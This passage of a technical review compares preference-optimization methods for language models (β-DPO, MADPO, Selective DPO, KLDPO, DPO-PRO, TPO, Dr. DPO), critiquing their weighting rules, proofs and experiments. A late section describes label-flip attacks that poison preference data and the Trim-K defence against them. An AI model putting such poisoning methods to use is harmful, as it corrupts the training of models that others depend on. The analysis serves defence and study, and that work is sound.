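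Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and derived the strength comparisons from the dataset's scores. They used a larger reward model to measure win rates against plain DPO. DPO-PoP had a win rate of 62.4%, and DPO with the score differences as target margins had 61.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Multiplying each pair's loss by its score difference gave 53.7%, so the scores were much more useful as targets than as weights.

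The method did better when GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger for a sample of 5,000 pairs. DPO-PoP beat DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for targets based on scores. GPT-4.1 agreed with the order implied by the scores on only 75% of the comparisons.

A different sampling scheme, which compares every pair with two weaker ones, raised accuracy on new pairs from 71% to 80%. But accuracy stayed just as high when the researchers replaced the strength judgements with random ones. The improvement probably came from training more often on weak preferences rather than from knowing their strength.

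### Confidence from a model's scores

CW-PO, from Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trains a small reward model on some human labels and uses it to label the remaining pairs. If d is the small model's score gap, the loss on a pair has the weight

2σ(|d|) − 1.

The weight is 0 for a gap of 0, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.76 for a gap of 2, so pairs with a large gap under the small model dominate training.

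The researchers measured how often a separate reward model scored each trained model's responses higher than those of the same model before preference training. With a 0.5-billion-parameter labeller and a 14-billion-parameter student, CW-PO applied to DPO averaged 75.6% over three datasets, compared with 73.7% for human labels. This is surprising because the small model's labels matched only 63–65% of the human labels on dialogue. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because each student started from a version fine-tuned on the responses preferred in its own labels, which gives the two scores different baselines.

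Comparing weight formulas gives better evidence that the weighting itself helps. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the formula above averaged 72.7% on dialogue data, while σ(|d|), which never gives a pair less than half weight, averaged 69.4%, though Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

γ-PO also favours clear pairs, but it uses the margin of the model in training. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, choose a target γ for each pair that lowers the loss

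−log σ( m − γ ),

with a penalty that keeps the targets from becoming too unequal. Lowering a target reduces the loss most when m is small or negative, so those pairs get the smallest targets.

The effect is mild. Suppose the target is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 1.5 at a margin of 3. Compared with a fixed target of 1, the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.62 for the close pair and rises from 0.12 to 0.18 for the clear one, so the clear pair still counts for less. If the model contradicts a label with a margin of −3, using a target of 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the weight only from 0.98 to 0.97.

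Sun and colleagues' formula doesn't support their description of γ-PO as label smoothing that is stronger for ambiguous pairs. For a positive margin, the equivalent smoothing rate has the same sign as the change in the target, so lowering the target on an ambiguous pair corresponds to a negative rate. The formula also assumes that the change is much smaller than the margin, which fails for near ties.

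Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a similar target in *ChARM* when training reward models for role-playing. They subtract the log-probability of the losing response from that of the winning one and treat the result as the model's confidence in the label. As written, the formula sums log-probabilities over whole responses, so a long losing response can produce a large target even if that response is good.

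### Methods that favour small margins

β-DPO does the opposite of γ-PO. It starts from an experiment by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's dialogue dataset. On the original pairs, whose responses are usually close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. When the researchers replaced the losing responses with ones from a small language model, a higher β helped. They concluded that close pairs need a low β and clear pairs a high one.

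The version for individual pairs sets

β = [ 1 + α (m − m₀) ] · β₀,

where m₀ is a running average of the margins, β₀ is the usual setting and α controls how much β varies. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and m₀ = 1, a pair with a margin of 3 gets a β of 0.2 and one with a margin of 0 gets 0.05. If people preferred y⁺ 73% of the time in both pairs, the difference between the two log-ratios would settle at 5 for the clear pair and 20 for the close one. The close pair therefore moves the model further from the reference.

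When the model contradicts a label strongly enough, the formula makes β negative, which reverses the label. In this example, β is zero at a margin of −1 and negative below that. *Margin Adaptive DPO* criticises β-DPO for these negative values.

Wu and colleagues found that setting β for each pair made training unstable. In a mixture with 40% clear pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for DPO and 16.8% with a separate β for each pair. Their final method sets one β for each training batch, based on the batch's average margin. It also samples 80% of each batch, favouring pairs with margins near the average. Its win rate was 34.9%.

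The sampling accounts for much of the improvement. For a 410-million-parameter model, the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was 26.2% with DPO, 27.2% with the changing β alone, 29.0% with sampling alone and 30.2% with both. At 2.8 billion parameters, the changing β helped more than sampling did, and the win rates, in the same order, were 51.5%, 55.2%, 53.4% and 57.1%.

Wu and colleagues also report that dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients improved results. They describe these as the pairs with the smallest differences and say they are especially prone to flipped labels. So within one paper, they treat small margins as a sign of both useful data and bad labels.

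MADPO, the method in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes its margin h from a separate reward model trained on the same labels. It multiplies the DPO loss by

σ( c · h ) / σ( h ) if h is above −τ, and by 1 otherwise.

The number c depends on the size of the gap h. It is above 1 for small gaps, equals 1 at the threshold τ, and is below 1 for larger gaps. The next table gives the weights for τ = 7 when c is about 4 for small gaps.

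| Reward model's margin for the reported label | Weight on the DPO loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 0.07 |
| −8 | 1.00 |

MADPO therefore raises the influence of a close pair only if the reward model scores the preferred response higher. If the model scores the rejected response slightly higher, the label loses most of its weight. But the label regains full weight if that difference exceeds the threshold, where the formula would otherwise produce very large weights. With many labels on a close pair, the method learns a margin of c times the true gap, so with c = 4, a gap of 0.5 would become 2 and a 62% preference would become 88%.

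Hyung Gyu Rho, who developed MADPO, trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise Reddit posts and had a language model compare the results on 1,000 posts. With ties counted as half, MADPO's win rate was 65–67% against DPO and 51–56% against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. In an ablation, DPO won about 72% of the time against the untrained model. Lowering only the weights on clear pairs raised this to about 75%, and changing only the weights on close pairs raised it to about 91%.

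Rho takes this as evidence that a model learns most from subtle preferences. But the change to close pairs also removes most of the influence of labels that the reward model slightly contradicts. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Opposite rules can both improve on DPO

| Method | Source of the score | What the score sets | Pairs that gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and ODPO | Human ratings or a reward model | Target margin | Large gap |
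| DPO-PoP | Comparisons of preference strength | Target margin and number of updates | Stronger preference |
| CW-PO | Small reward model | Weight | Large gap |
| γ-PO | Model in training | Target margin | Large margin |
| β-DPO | Model in training | β | Small margin |
| MADPO | Reward model trained on the same labels | Weight | Small gap, if the reward model agrees with the label |

Sun and colleagues tested β-DPO and γ-PO on the same data, so comparing the two methods shows how much the direction matters. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

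| Model | DPO | β-DPO | γ-PO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.8 | 48.2 | 47.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 23.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.8 | 68.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3 | 32.4 | 34.4 |

Both methods scored higher than DPO on every model, but the standard errors are about 1.2 to 1.5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. γ-PO also improved SimPO by 1.1 to 1.9 points on three of the models and by 5.7 on Qwen. A later section compares γ-PO with one-rate corrections.

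The data for this test contain no disagreement between annotators. The researchers generated five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Scoring the responses again would give the same labels. So if the model in training gives a pair a margin near zero, it has either not learned ArmoRM's preference or ranks the responses by something else.

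### What a score near zero can mean

A score near zero has at least three possible causes. People may be evenly split, the model may not have learned to judge this kind of pair, or its margins may all be too small. The last cause is common in DPO, where margins start at zero and depend on β.

Suppose four reward models give a pair scores of +2, +2, −2 and −2, and four others all give it 0. Both groups average zero, so CW-PO would give the pair a weight of zero either way if it used this average. Chittepu and colleagues mention a method that sets target margins to the average gap across several reward models, and it would also treat the two groups alike.

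Yet the two groups should be treated differently. In the divided group, each model gives one response a fairly high probability of winning, but two of the four models must be badly wrong. If all four are equally credible, their average prediction gives the first response a 50% chance of winning. One new label in its favour makes the models that score it +2 more credible and raises its chance of winning the next comparison to 79%. In the group that agrees on zero, every model gives either label the same probability, so a new label changes neither the models' credibility nor the 50% prediction. If these models are right, more data would only confirm that people are split.

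But models can also agree on zero because they all lack the same knowledge. The table shows what would usually distinguish the three causes.

| Cause of the score near zero | Labels from many people | Separately trained models | Effect of more training on similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are split | Close to even | Agree on a score near zero | Score stays near zero |
| The model has not learned the case | Mostly agree | Often disagree, but may share the gap in knowledge | Score moves away from zero |
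| The scale is too small | Mostly agree | Agree on the winner, with small margins | Depends on whether training also increases the scale |

Repeated labels give the most direct evidence. If 88% of people prefer one response, five annotators will all agree 53% of the time, compared with 6% if people are evenly split. Five labels per pair cost five times as much as one, and a single five-person vote, unanimous or divided, still leaves some doubt. Telling whether a split comes from different tastes or from a near tie would also require asking the same people again.

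An ensemble of models needs no new labels, but the developer has to train each member, and members with similar training can make the same mistakes. *Less is More* (2025) found that implicit margins from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with a separate reward model's scores. The reward model gave strongly negative scores to some pairs with large positive implicit margins. A pair could also be clear according to one strong reward model's scores and ambiguous according to those of another with a similar benchmark result. Agreement within one model family is therefore weak evidence that a pair is ambiguous to people.

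Held-out scoring, as in UNM-DPO, requires several training runs. It guards against memorised labels but not self-confirmation, and it can't distinguish disagreement among people from gaps in what the model has learned.

Checking the scale of a model's margins is easier. If responses that the model gives a 60% chance of winning actually win 80% of held-out comparisons, its margins in that range should be about 3.4 times as large. But a single correction for the whole dataset fails if the right scale varies between prompts.

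### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined why annotators' votes split. They developed a list of causes from 100 randomly chosen disagreements in each of two datasets. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 new examples from each dataset to see how well they agreed.

Earlier work had found that annotators favour long responses on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about the right length. Some annotators disagreed about how to organise an answer, or preferred responses suited to users with different backgrounds and goals. For some prompts, such as requests for creative writing, preferences depended on personal taste.

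Refusals also often caused annotators to disagree, such as about whether a model should decline a request because of safety concerns or because it couldn't help. They also disagreed when both responses were refusals, for example about how the model should decline.

A better model would not remove these disagreements. It might learn that half of the annotators want a short answer, and its margin would then correctly be zero. Lowering the weight on such pairs avoids forcing one taste on everyone, but it also discards evidence about when a model should refuse, which developers may need to decide.

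### Should developers drop difficult pairs?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that difficult pairs harm training because they exceed what a model can learn. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the data randomly into halves and train a DPO model on each half.
2. Use each model to calculate the DPO loss on the half it has not seen.
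3. Repeat this with two more random splits, which gives six models and three losses per pair.
4. Average the losses, drop the pairs with the highest averages, and train on the rest from easy to difficult.

The researchers dropped half of the UltraFeedback data. The table compares the results with those from DPO on all pairs and from two corrections for wrong labels. Relabelling used ArmoRM to correct the labels, and smoothing assumed that each label had a 60% chance of being right. The figures are AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

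| Method | Mistral-7B, length-adjusted | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-adjusted | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| DPO with relabelling | 15.4 | 13.1 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| DPO with smoothing | 15.2 | 12.7 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

These gains are large. Easy pairs in random order did about as well as the same pairs in order of difficulty, so most of the benefit came from dropping the difficult ones. The length adjustment removes around 30% of the gain, and the researchers acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses. This may be because, if most labels in a dataset favour long answers, pairs in which the shorter answer won have high held-out losses and are among the first to be dropped.

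Gao and colleagues also tested whether difficult pairs are simply mislabelled. They reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, and performance still fell when training reached those pairs. This rules out the idea that nearly all of these labels were wrong. But reversing a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the reversal would leave 70% wrong, and if people were evenly split, it would make no difference.

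The best evidence that the weights measure model ignorance comes from comparing models of different sizes. On the same small dataset, the estimated best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The labels were the same, so the larger model could apparently learn from pairs that harmed the smaller one, though it might instead just tolerate bad labels better. Each share comes from a parabola fitted to the win rates, so the exact figures are uncertain.

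They also found that models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in a similar order across 40 training runs. This shows that difficulty is a stable property of a pair, but a pair with a flipped label or evenly split annotators would also be difficult in every run.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine two kinds of score. Earlier work had recommended pairs with large gaps from a reward model or small implicit margins, and these rules often conflict. Their measure, alignment potential, is

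| reward model's gap | − | model's own margin |.

A high value means that the reward model's scores for the two responses differ clearly and the language model's do not yet. This makes the value closer to a measure of model ignorance than either model's score difference alone.

The absolute values matter when the two models disagree. In one example, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2 and the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the difference would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, almost seven times the average, and the wrong label would look especially useful. With them, the difference is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of 1.3.

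The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the 40% of pairs with the highest values. This raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval by 2.5 and 6.2 points compared with a random 40%, and did better than selecting by either score alone. ArmoRM supplied both the labels and the reward gaps, so the test shows that the measure finds what a model has yet to learn from ArmoRM, but not that it can identify disagreement between people.

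Huang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, always training on the pair whose margin is furthest from its true value takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The setting gives every response its own adjustable score and assumes that the true preferences are known. When labels are noisy and the true preferences are unknown, a pair with a flipped label can look like the one with the largest remaining error.

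### How much a difficult pair can teach

These results conflict with MADPO's mainly over pairs with small positive margins, which MADPO amplifies and Selective DPO drops. Close pairs contributed most of MADPO's improvement. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, DPO agreed with the labels on about 71% of new pairs from UltraFeedback. If that also holds for the held-out models in Selective DPO, the most difficult half consists of the 29% of pairs whose labels the models contradict and the 21% with the smallest positive margins. The methods still treat many pairs alike, because MADPO also gives little weight to labels that its reward model slightly contradicts.

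Statistical theory partly supports the view that close pairs are informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one label provides Fisher information p(1 − p) about a pair's margin, where p is the preference probability. This is 0.25 for a margin of 0 and about 0.05 for a margin of 3.

But a model has to learn which features people value, and how much a pair tells us about a feature's weight also depends on how much the responses differ in that feature. Suppose two responses differ only in quality, and each point of quality adds 1 to the reward. The information about this weight is the squared quality gap times p(1 − p), which is 0.01 at a gap of 0.2, 0.42 at a gap of 2 and 0.09 at a gap of 6. The most informative pairs have a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of people choose the better response.

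Near ties can be very informative when the responses have different strengths. If one answer is two points more detailed, the other is two points more concise, and people value both qualities equally, the gap is zero. Yet a label on this pair carries information of 1.0 about the difference between the two weights, more than any pair in the previous example. Two nearly identical answers also have a gap of zero, but a label on them provides almost no information about what people value. A weight based only on the size of the margin is the same for both pairs.

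## Does worst-case reweighting protect against mislabelled pairs?

Another way to deal with an unreliable dataset is to train for the worst version of it. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the developer chooses a measure of distance between datasets and a limit ρ. Training then looks for the model that solves

min over models of [ max over datasets within distance ρ of the real one of the average loss ].

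Worst-case reweighting is like a game against an opponent who can change the data, up to a limit, to make the current model's loss as high as possible. This worst-case loss is an upper bound on the model's loss on every dataset within the limit, including the correctly labelled version of the data if it is within the limit.

But the bound may be too loose to help. The opponent starts from the noisy data and makes whatever change raises the loss most, and that change may not bring the labels any closer to the correct ones.

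### Which pairs gain weight

In the simplest version, the opponent can only change how much each pair counts. Suppose there are n pairs with losses ℓᵢ, and the opponent chooses weights vᵢ that add up to one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal weights is the sum of vᵢ log(n vᵢ), which is zero when every weight is 1/n. With a price τ on each unit of this distance, the opponent maximises

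Σ vᵢ ℓᵢ − τ Σ vᵢ log(n vᵢ).

Setting the derivative with respect to vᵢ to zero, with a multiplier μ that keeps the sum of the weights at one, gives ℓᵢ − τ( log(n vᵢ) + 1 ) − μ = 0. Therefore

vᵢ is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ / τ).

A looser limit on the distance corresponds to a smaller τ and more unequal weights. With the DPO loss of −log p, the weight at τ = 1 is proportional to 1/p. The table shows the resulting weights for four pairs, along with the weights under total variation, a distance equal to the share of weight moved from some pairs to others.

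| Pair | Model's probability for the label | Loss | Equal weights | KL, τ = 1 | Total variation, limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.05 | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| B | 73% | 0.31 | 25% | 9% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 0.69 | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 2.30 | 25% | 69% | 55% |

Pair D gains the most weight under both distances. It might come from a group of users whose preferences the model fits poorly, in which case the extra weight is useful, but its label might also have been flipped.

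Suppose a model has learned the right preferences on a set of obvious pairs and gives every correct label a probability of 95%. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the model gives each of those a probability of 5%. At τ = 1, reweighting raises the flipped labels' share of the total weight from 20% to 83%. The losses and weights would be the same if these 20% were correct labels from neglected users, so a developer who reweights by loss alone has to decide in advance which case is more likely.

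### KLDPO, WDPO and the total-variation version

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies DRO to DPO in two ways. The first, KLDPO, uses the weights derived above. It weights each pair's DPO loss by exp(ℓ/τ), rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

DPO already multiplies each pair's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label, so labels that the model contradicts have more effect. At τ = 1, KLDPO changes this factor to (1 − p)/p, which has no upper limit. A label with a probability of 1% then has 99 times as much effect on the gradient as one with a probability of 50%, compared with about twice as much under DPO. The KLDPO experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model set τ to 0.005, where a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight.

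The second method, WDPO, lets the opponent alter the pairs themselves. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the data would have to move, and how far, to turn one dataset into another. Finding the exact worst case would be too expensive, so WDPO approximates it with a penalty:

DPO loss + ρ · √( average of ‖∇ℓ‖² ).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the data in the pair, not the model's parameters. The penalty discourages a model whose loss changes sharply when the data changes slightly. An approximation for small changes may not capture a flipped label, because the label jumps from one value to the other.

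Xu and colleagues designed KLDPO and WDPO for cases where the people who label the data differ from the people who later use the model. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it as the desired emotion shifted towards anger. DPO did best near the original mixture but got worse as the shift grew, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed roughly stable. In another experiment, ArmoRM supplied the preferences, and both methods beat DPO on five scoring criteria, including three not used in training.

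They also trained Llama models on the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest out of ten, then ran general benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO raised accuracy on instruction following from 62% to as much as 75%, but lowered it on multistep reasoning from 44% to 34–36%. None of these main experiments added wrong labels. When one reward model supplies every label, a high loss usually means that the language model has yet to learn that reward model's preference, and these conditions favour KLDPO.

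The theory doesn't cover wrong labels either. For log-linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that the fitted parameters approach the best worst-case parameters at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as many pairs instead of four times as many. Those best worst-case parameters are defined relative to the process that produced the training labels, so if that process includes flips, more data won't remove their effect.

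*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation and applies it to separate reward models as well as DPO. It calculates the worst-case weights within each training batch. In a batch of 64 pairs with a limit of 0.1, the pair with the highest loss gets about 12% of the weight and the six with the lowest losses get none, so a single flipped pair could have far more influence than any other pair in the batch.

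They aim to handle prompts and tasks that differ from the training data. They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on the Unified-Feedback collection and evaluated them on two other datasets, so this again tests robustness to shifted data rather than to wrong labels. Robust training made the reward models more accurate on average, with the clearest gains in reasoning.

### Letting only the labels change

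Worst-case reweighting of whole pairs can also concentrate on unusual prompts that hardly matter. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for this in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO-PRO, keeps the prompts and responses fixed and lets only the probability of each label change.

The method needs an estimate s of the share of people who prefer the first response, for example from several votes or a reward model. The opponent can choose any share s′ that satisfies

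(s′ − s)² ≤ ρ · s(1 − s).

The worst case is at one end of this range. If the model favours the first response, s′ is s − √(ρ s(1 − s)), and if it favours the second, s′ is s + √(ρ s(1 − s)), with both kept between 0 and 1. For a share of 70% and ρ = 0.1, these values are about 56% and 84%, so a model that agrees with the majority learns a preference of 56% instead of 70%. At this ρ, if the majority is smaller than 65%, the best margin is zero and the pair counts as a tie.

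When a pair has only one label, s is 0 or 1, so the permitted range is a single value and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. This is the case for most public preference data unless the developer smooths the labels first. With smoothing, DPO-PRO sets higher targets for suspicious labels, meaning those the model contradicts. If smoothing sets s to 90% and ρ is 0.1, the target is 81% for a label that agrees with the model but above 99% for one that the model contradicts.

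Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter model. They took preference probabilities from a reward model and mixed each one with the probability of the opposite preference. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's responses that the same reward model scored above the dataset's preferred response.

| Share of the opposite preference | DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
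|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| 30% | 28.2 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| 60% | 21.8 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 24.1 |

The paper says DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level on this measure, but DPO did better than all three versions at 30%. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, DPO-PRO was ahead of DPO only at 60%.

It makes sense that DPO-PRO's caution helped most when the data were misleading overall. Mixing in 30% of the opposite preference turns a preference of 90% into 66%, and DPO-PRO moves it still closer to 50%. Mixing in 60% turns it into 42%, so the labels favour the wrong response and learning less from them is an advantage.

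A second test had Llama 3 8B write reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. With no added noise, DPO won 55% of comparisons against the training examples and DPO-PRO won 35%. With 30% noise, DPO won 45% and DPO-PRO won 64%. There is no obvious reason for DPO-PRO to do so much better with worse labels, so the evaluation may be unreliable.

### TPO

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines three Wasserstein limits on the opponent, one each for changes to the weight of each group of examples, the numerical representation of each prompt, and the labels. The opponent can alter the representations only slightly and can flip up to a share ρ of each label.

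The last part has a simple form. Flipping a label with margin m changes its loss from −log p to −log(1 − p), an increase of exactly m. The opponent gains from flipping only if m is positive, so the worst-case loss is

−log p + ρ · max(m, 0).

For positive margins, TPO's loss is the cDPO loss with a flip rate of ρ, so it has the same finite target margin. For negative margins, it is the ordinary DPO loss. Like DPO-PRO, TPO therefore reduces overconfidence in labels that match the model's ranking but doesn't discount labels that conflict with it.

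The main experiment used the same collection of emotional texts as the GPT-2 test above. The researchers changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and shifted the emotions the reward favoured. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO's accuracy was 82.6% and TPO's was 85.3% under all three changes together. When only the preferences shifted, DPO scored 82.9%, TPO's label part alone 83.3%, its prompt part alone 85.0%, and the full method 85.4%. Most of TPO's gain under shifted preferences seems to come from the part that alters prompts.

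Jian and Yang also tested the effect of wrong labels. With randomly chosen flips, rDPO did best and TPO usually beat DPO. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, TPO did best at the higher flip rates. They suggest that TPO's penalty on large margins makes the model less overconfident.

TPO's benchmark results also cast doubt on KLDPO's. Jian and Yang trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama with plain DPO, and it scored 75.4% on instruction following and 19.5% on hard mathematics. Xu and colleagues' DPO model scored 62% and 3%. The two groups trained differently, but KLDPO's best instruction-following score, 75%, is no higher than Jian and Yang's for plain DPO, so some of KLDPO's apparent gain may come from a weak baseline.

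### Dr. DPO reweights in the opposite direction

The group behind β-DPO also developed Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present it as DRO for wrong labels. Its loss is

−β′ · log( average of exp(−ℓ/β′) ),

where β′ controls how unequal the weights are. The gradient gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), or p^(1/β′). The minus sign in the exponent reverses KLDPO's rule. At the default β′ = 1, pairs A to D in the first table get 42%, 32%, 22% and 4% of the weight, so the most suspicious label loses the most influence. In the earlier example of obvious pairs with 20% flips, the flips' share of the weight falls to about 1%.

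The reversal arises because Wu and colleagues define the objective so that the opponent maximises the log-likelihood, which is minus the loss. The opponent therefore picks the nearby dataset that the model fits best. In their example, a correct pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair has one of −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the correct pair gets a weight of 2.0 and the flipped pair gets 0.0, which the paper calls a worst-case distribution. In a real worst case, the flipped pair would get the weight of 2.0.

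According to the theorem behind the method, the Dr. DPO loss plus a sampling error is an upper bound on the loss under the correct labels. But the proof bounds the log-likelihood from above and then drops the minus sign in the definition of the loss. With the sign restored, the result is a lower bound, apart from a constant that depends on the permitted distance. The paper's example also contradicts the theorem. The average loss of its two pairs is 0.55, and the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17. An upper bound would have to be at least 0.55, since the original dataset is always within the permitted distance. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss on correct labels.

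Dr. DPO can still work well against flips. At β′ = 1, minimising its loss over the whole dataset means maximising the average probability of the reported labels. Uniform flips below 50% don't change which preferences maximise this average, as with the robust part of ROPO. If the model gives a reported label probability p, the pair's combined weight is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls to zero for labels that the model strongly contradicts. But like ROPO and Hölder-DPO, Dr. DPO exaggerates preferences and can dismiss correct labels that contradict a biased model.

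Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. With no added flips, Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 63.6% for DPO and 64.4% for rDPO. With 40% of labels flipped at random, the figures were 58.8% for Dr. DPO, 55.2% for DPO and 57.1% for rDPO. GPT-4 also compared the models' responses with the dataset's preferred responses. Dr. DPO's win rate was 56.7% without added flips and 61.7% with 40% flips, while DPO's was 54.4% and 49.0%. Wrong labels should not make a model better, so Dr. DPO's higher win rate with flips suggests that differences of several points between runs may be due to chance.

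These experiments tested wrong labels, where favouring low-loss pairs is reasonable. The same rule is a poor choice for neglected users, and Dr. DPO did worse than DPO in Jian and Yang's tests with shifted preferences.

### A limited number of hostile flips

An attacker who can flip some of the labels would choose the flips that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that the attacker can flip at most K of the N labels, and that the developer knows K but not which labels were flipped.

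The defence relies on a property of log-linear models. Let u be the difference between the features of the two responses. Flipping the label changes the pair's gradient from −(1 − p)βu to pβu. The change is βu, whatever the model has learned so far. The length of this vector is the pair's impact score. It doesn't depend on the label, and the developer can calculate it before training.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the pair ranked r a weight of exp( −(K + 1 − r)/τ ), where τ now controls how gradually the weights change. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair has a weight of 0.09 and the pair ranked 48,000th has a weight close to 1. Neither method is designed to identify the flips. Because the scores don't depend on the model's margins, they can't reinforce a biased model's mistakes.

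For any choice of at most K flips, the average gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient on the full, correctly labelled dataset by at most

B + K · δ / (N − K).

The second term covers flips among the remaining pairs, and δ is the highest score left after trimming. B is the error from discarding pairs, which would exist even if nobody had attacked the data. Yang and colleagues show that B is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K highest scores.

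This guarantee doesn't show that trimming beats doing nothing. Without a defence, K flips can change DPO's average gradient by at most S/N, which is only one part of the upper limit on B. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 1, the others have 0.2, and K is 100. The limit is 0.10 without a defence. With Trim-K, the surviving flips contribute at most 0.02, but B could be as large as 0.12. Trimming helps if the model would have learned roughly the same things from the discarded pairs as from the rest. That is hard to check without correct labels, and the pairs with the largest feature differences are often the most informative. The guarantee also requires K to be at least the real number of flips.

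### When caution costs accuracy

The methods prepare for different problems, and most of the main experiments match the problem that the method's designers had in mind.

| Method | What can change | What this represents | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | Weight of each pair | Preferences that are too rare in the data | Shifted preferences |
| Total-variation version | Weight of each pair | Unfamiliar prompts and tasks | Shifted prompts and tasks |
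| WDPO | Contents of each pair | Slightly different data | Shifted preferences |
| DPO-PRO | Share of people preferring each response | Unreliable estimates of that share | Reversed preferences |
| TPO | Group sizes, prompts and labels | Several shifts at once | Shifts, plus wrong labels |
| Dr. DPO | Weight of each pair, in the model's favour | Labels that the model contradicts | Wrong labels |
| Trim-K | At most K labels | Sabotage | Wrong labels |

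The next table uses the earlier pair, with a true preference of 90%, to show how caution changes the effect of ordinary flips. It gives the preferences a model would learn from many labels on this pair, with no flips and with a flip rate of 20%.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90% | 74% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 75% | 63% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 81% | 60% |
| TPO's label part, ρ = 0.2 | 72% | 59% |
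| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 99% | 89% |

Flipped labels have already moved the reported preference towards 50%, and the three worst-case methods move it even closer to 50%. Only Dr. DPO moves it back. Its result of 89% is nearly correct only by luck, because the same setting turns a 90% preference into 99% when no labels are flipped.

Weaker preferences help if future users agree with each other less than the annotators did. They can also help when each pair has only one label, because TPO's label part then has a finite target margin, which KLDPO and DPO lack.

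Methods that reweight by loss have a further problem when noise varies between pairs. In the earlier example where labels flip only on long pairs, even a model that predicts the reported labels as well as possible has an average loss of 0.33 on short pairs and 0.64 on long ones. A worst-case method would keep giving long pairs extra weight after the model had learned all it could from their labels. Reweighting whole groups, as TPO does, averages out isolated flips but has the same problem if one group's labels are noisier than another's.

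## How do the methods perform when labels are flipped on purpose?

Experimenters who flip labels on purpose know which ones are wrong, so they can check whether a method finds them and compare the result with training on the original labels. But their choice of which labels to flip largely determines which method does best. These experiments also can't show whether real annotators make the same mistakes.

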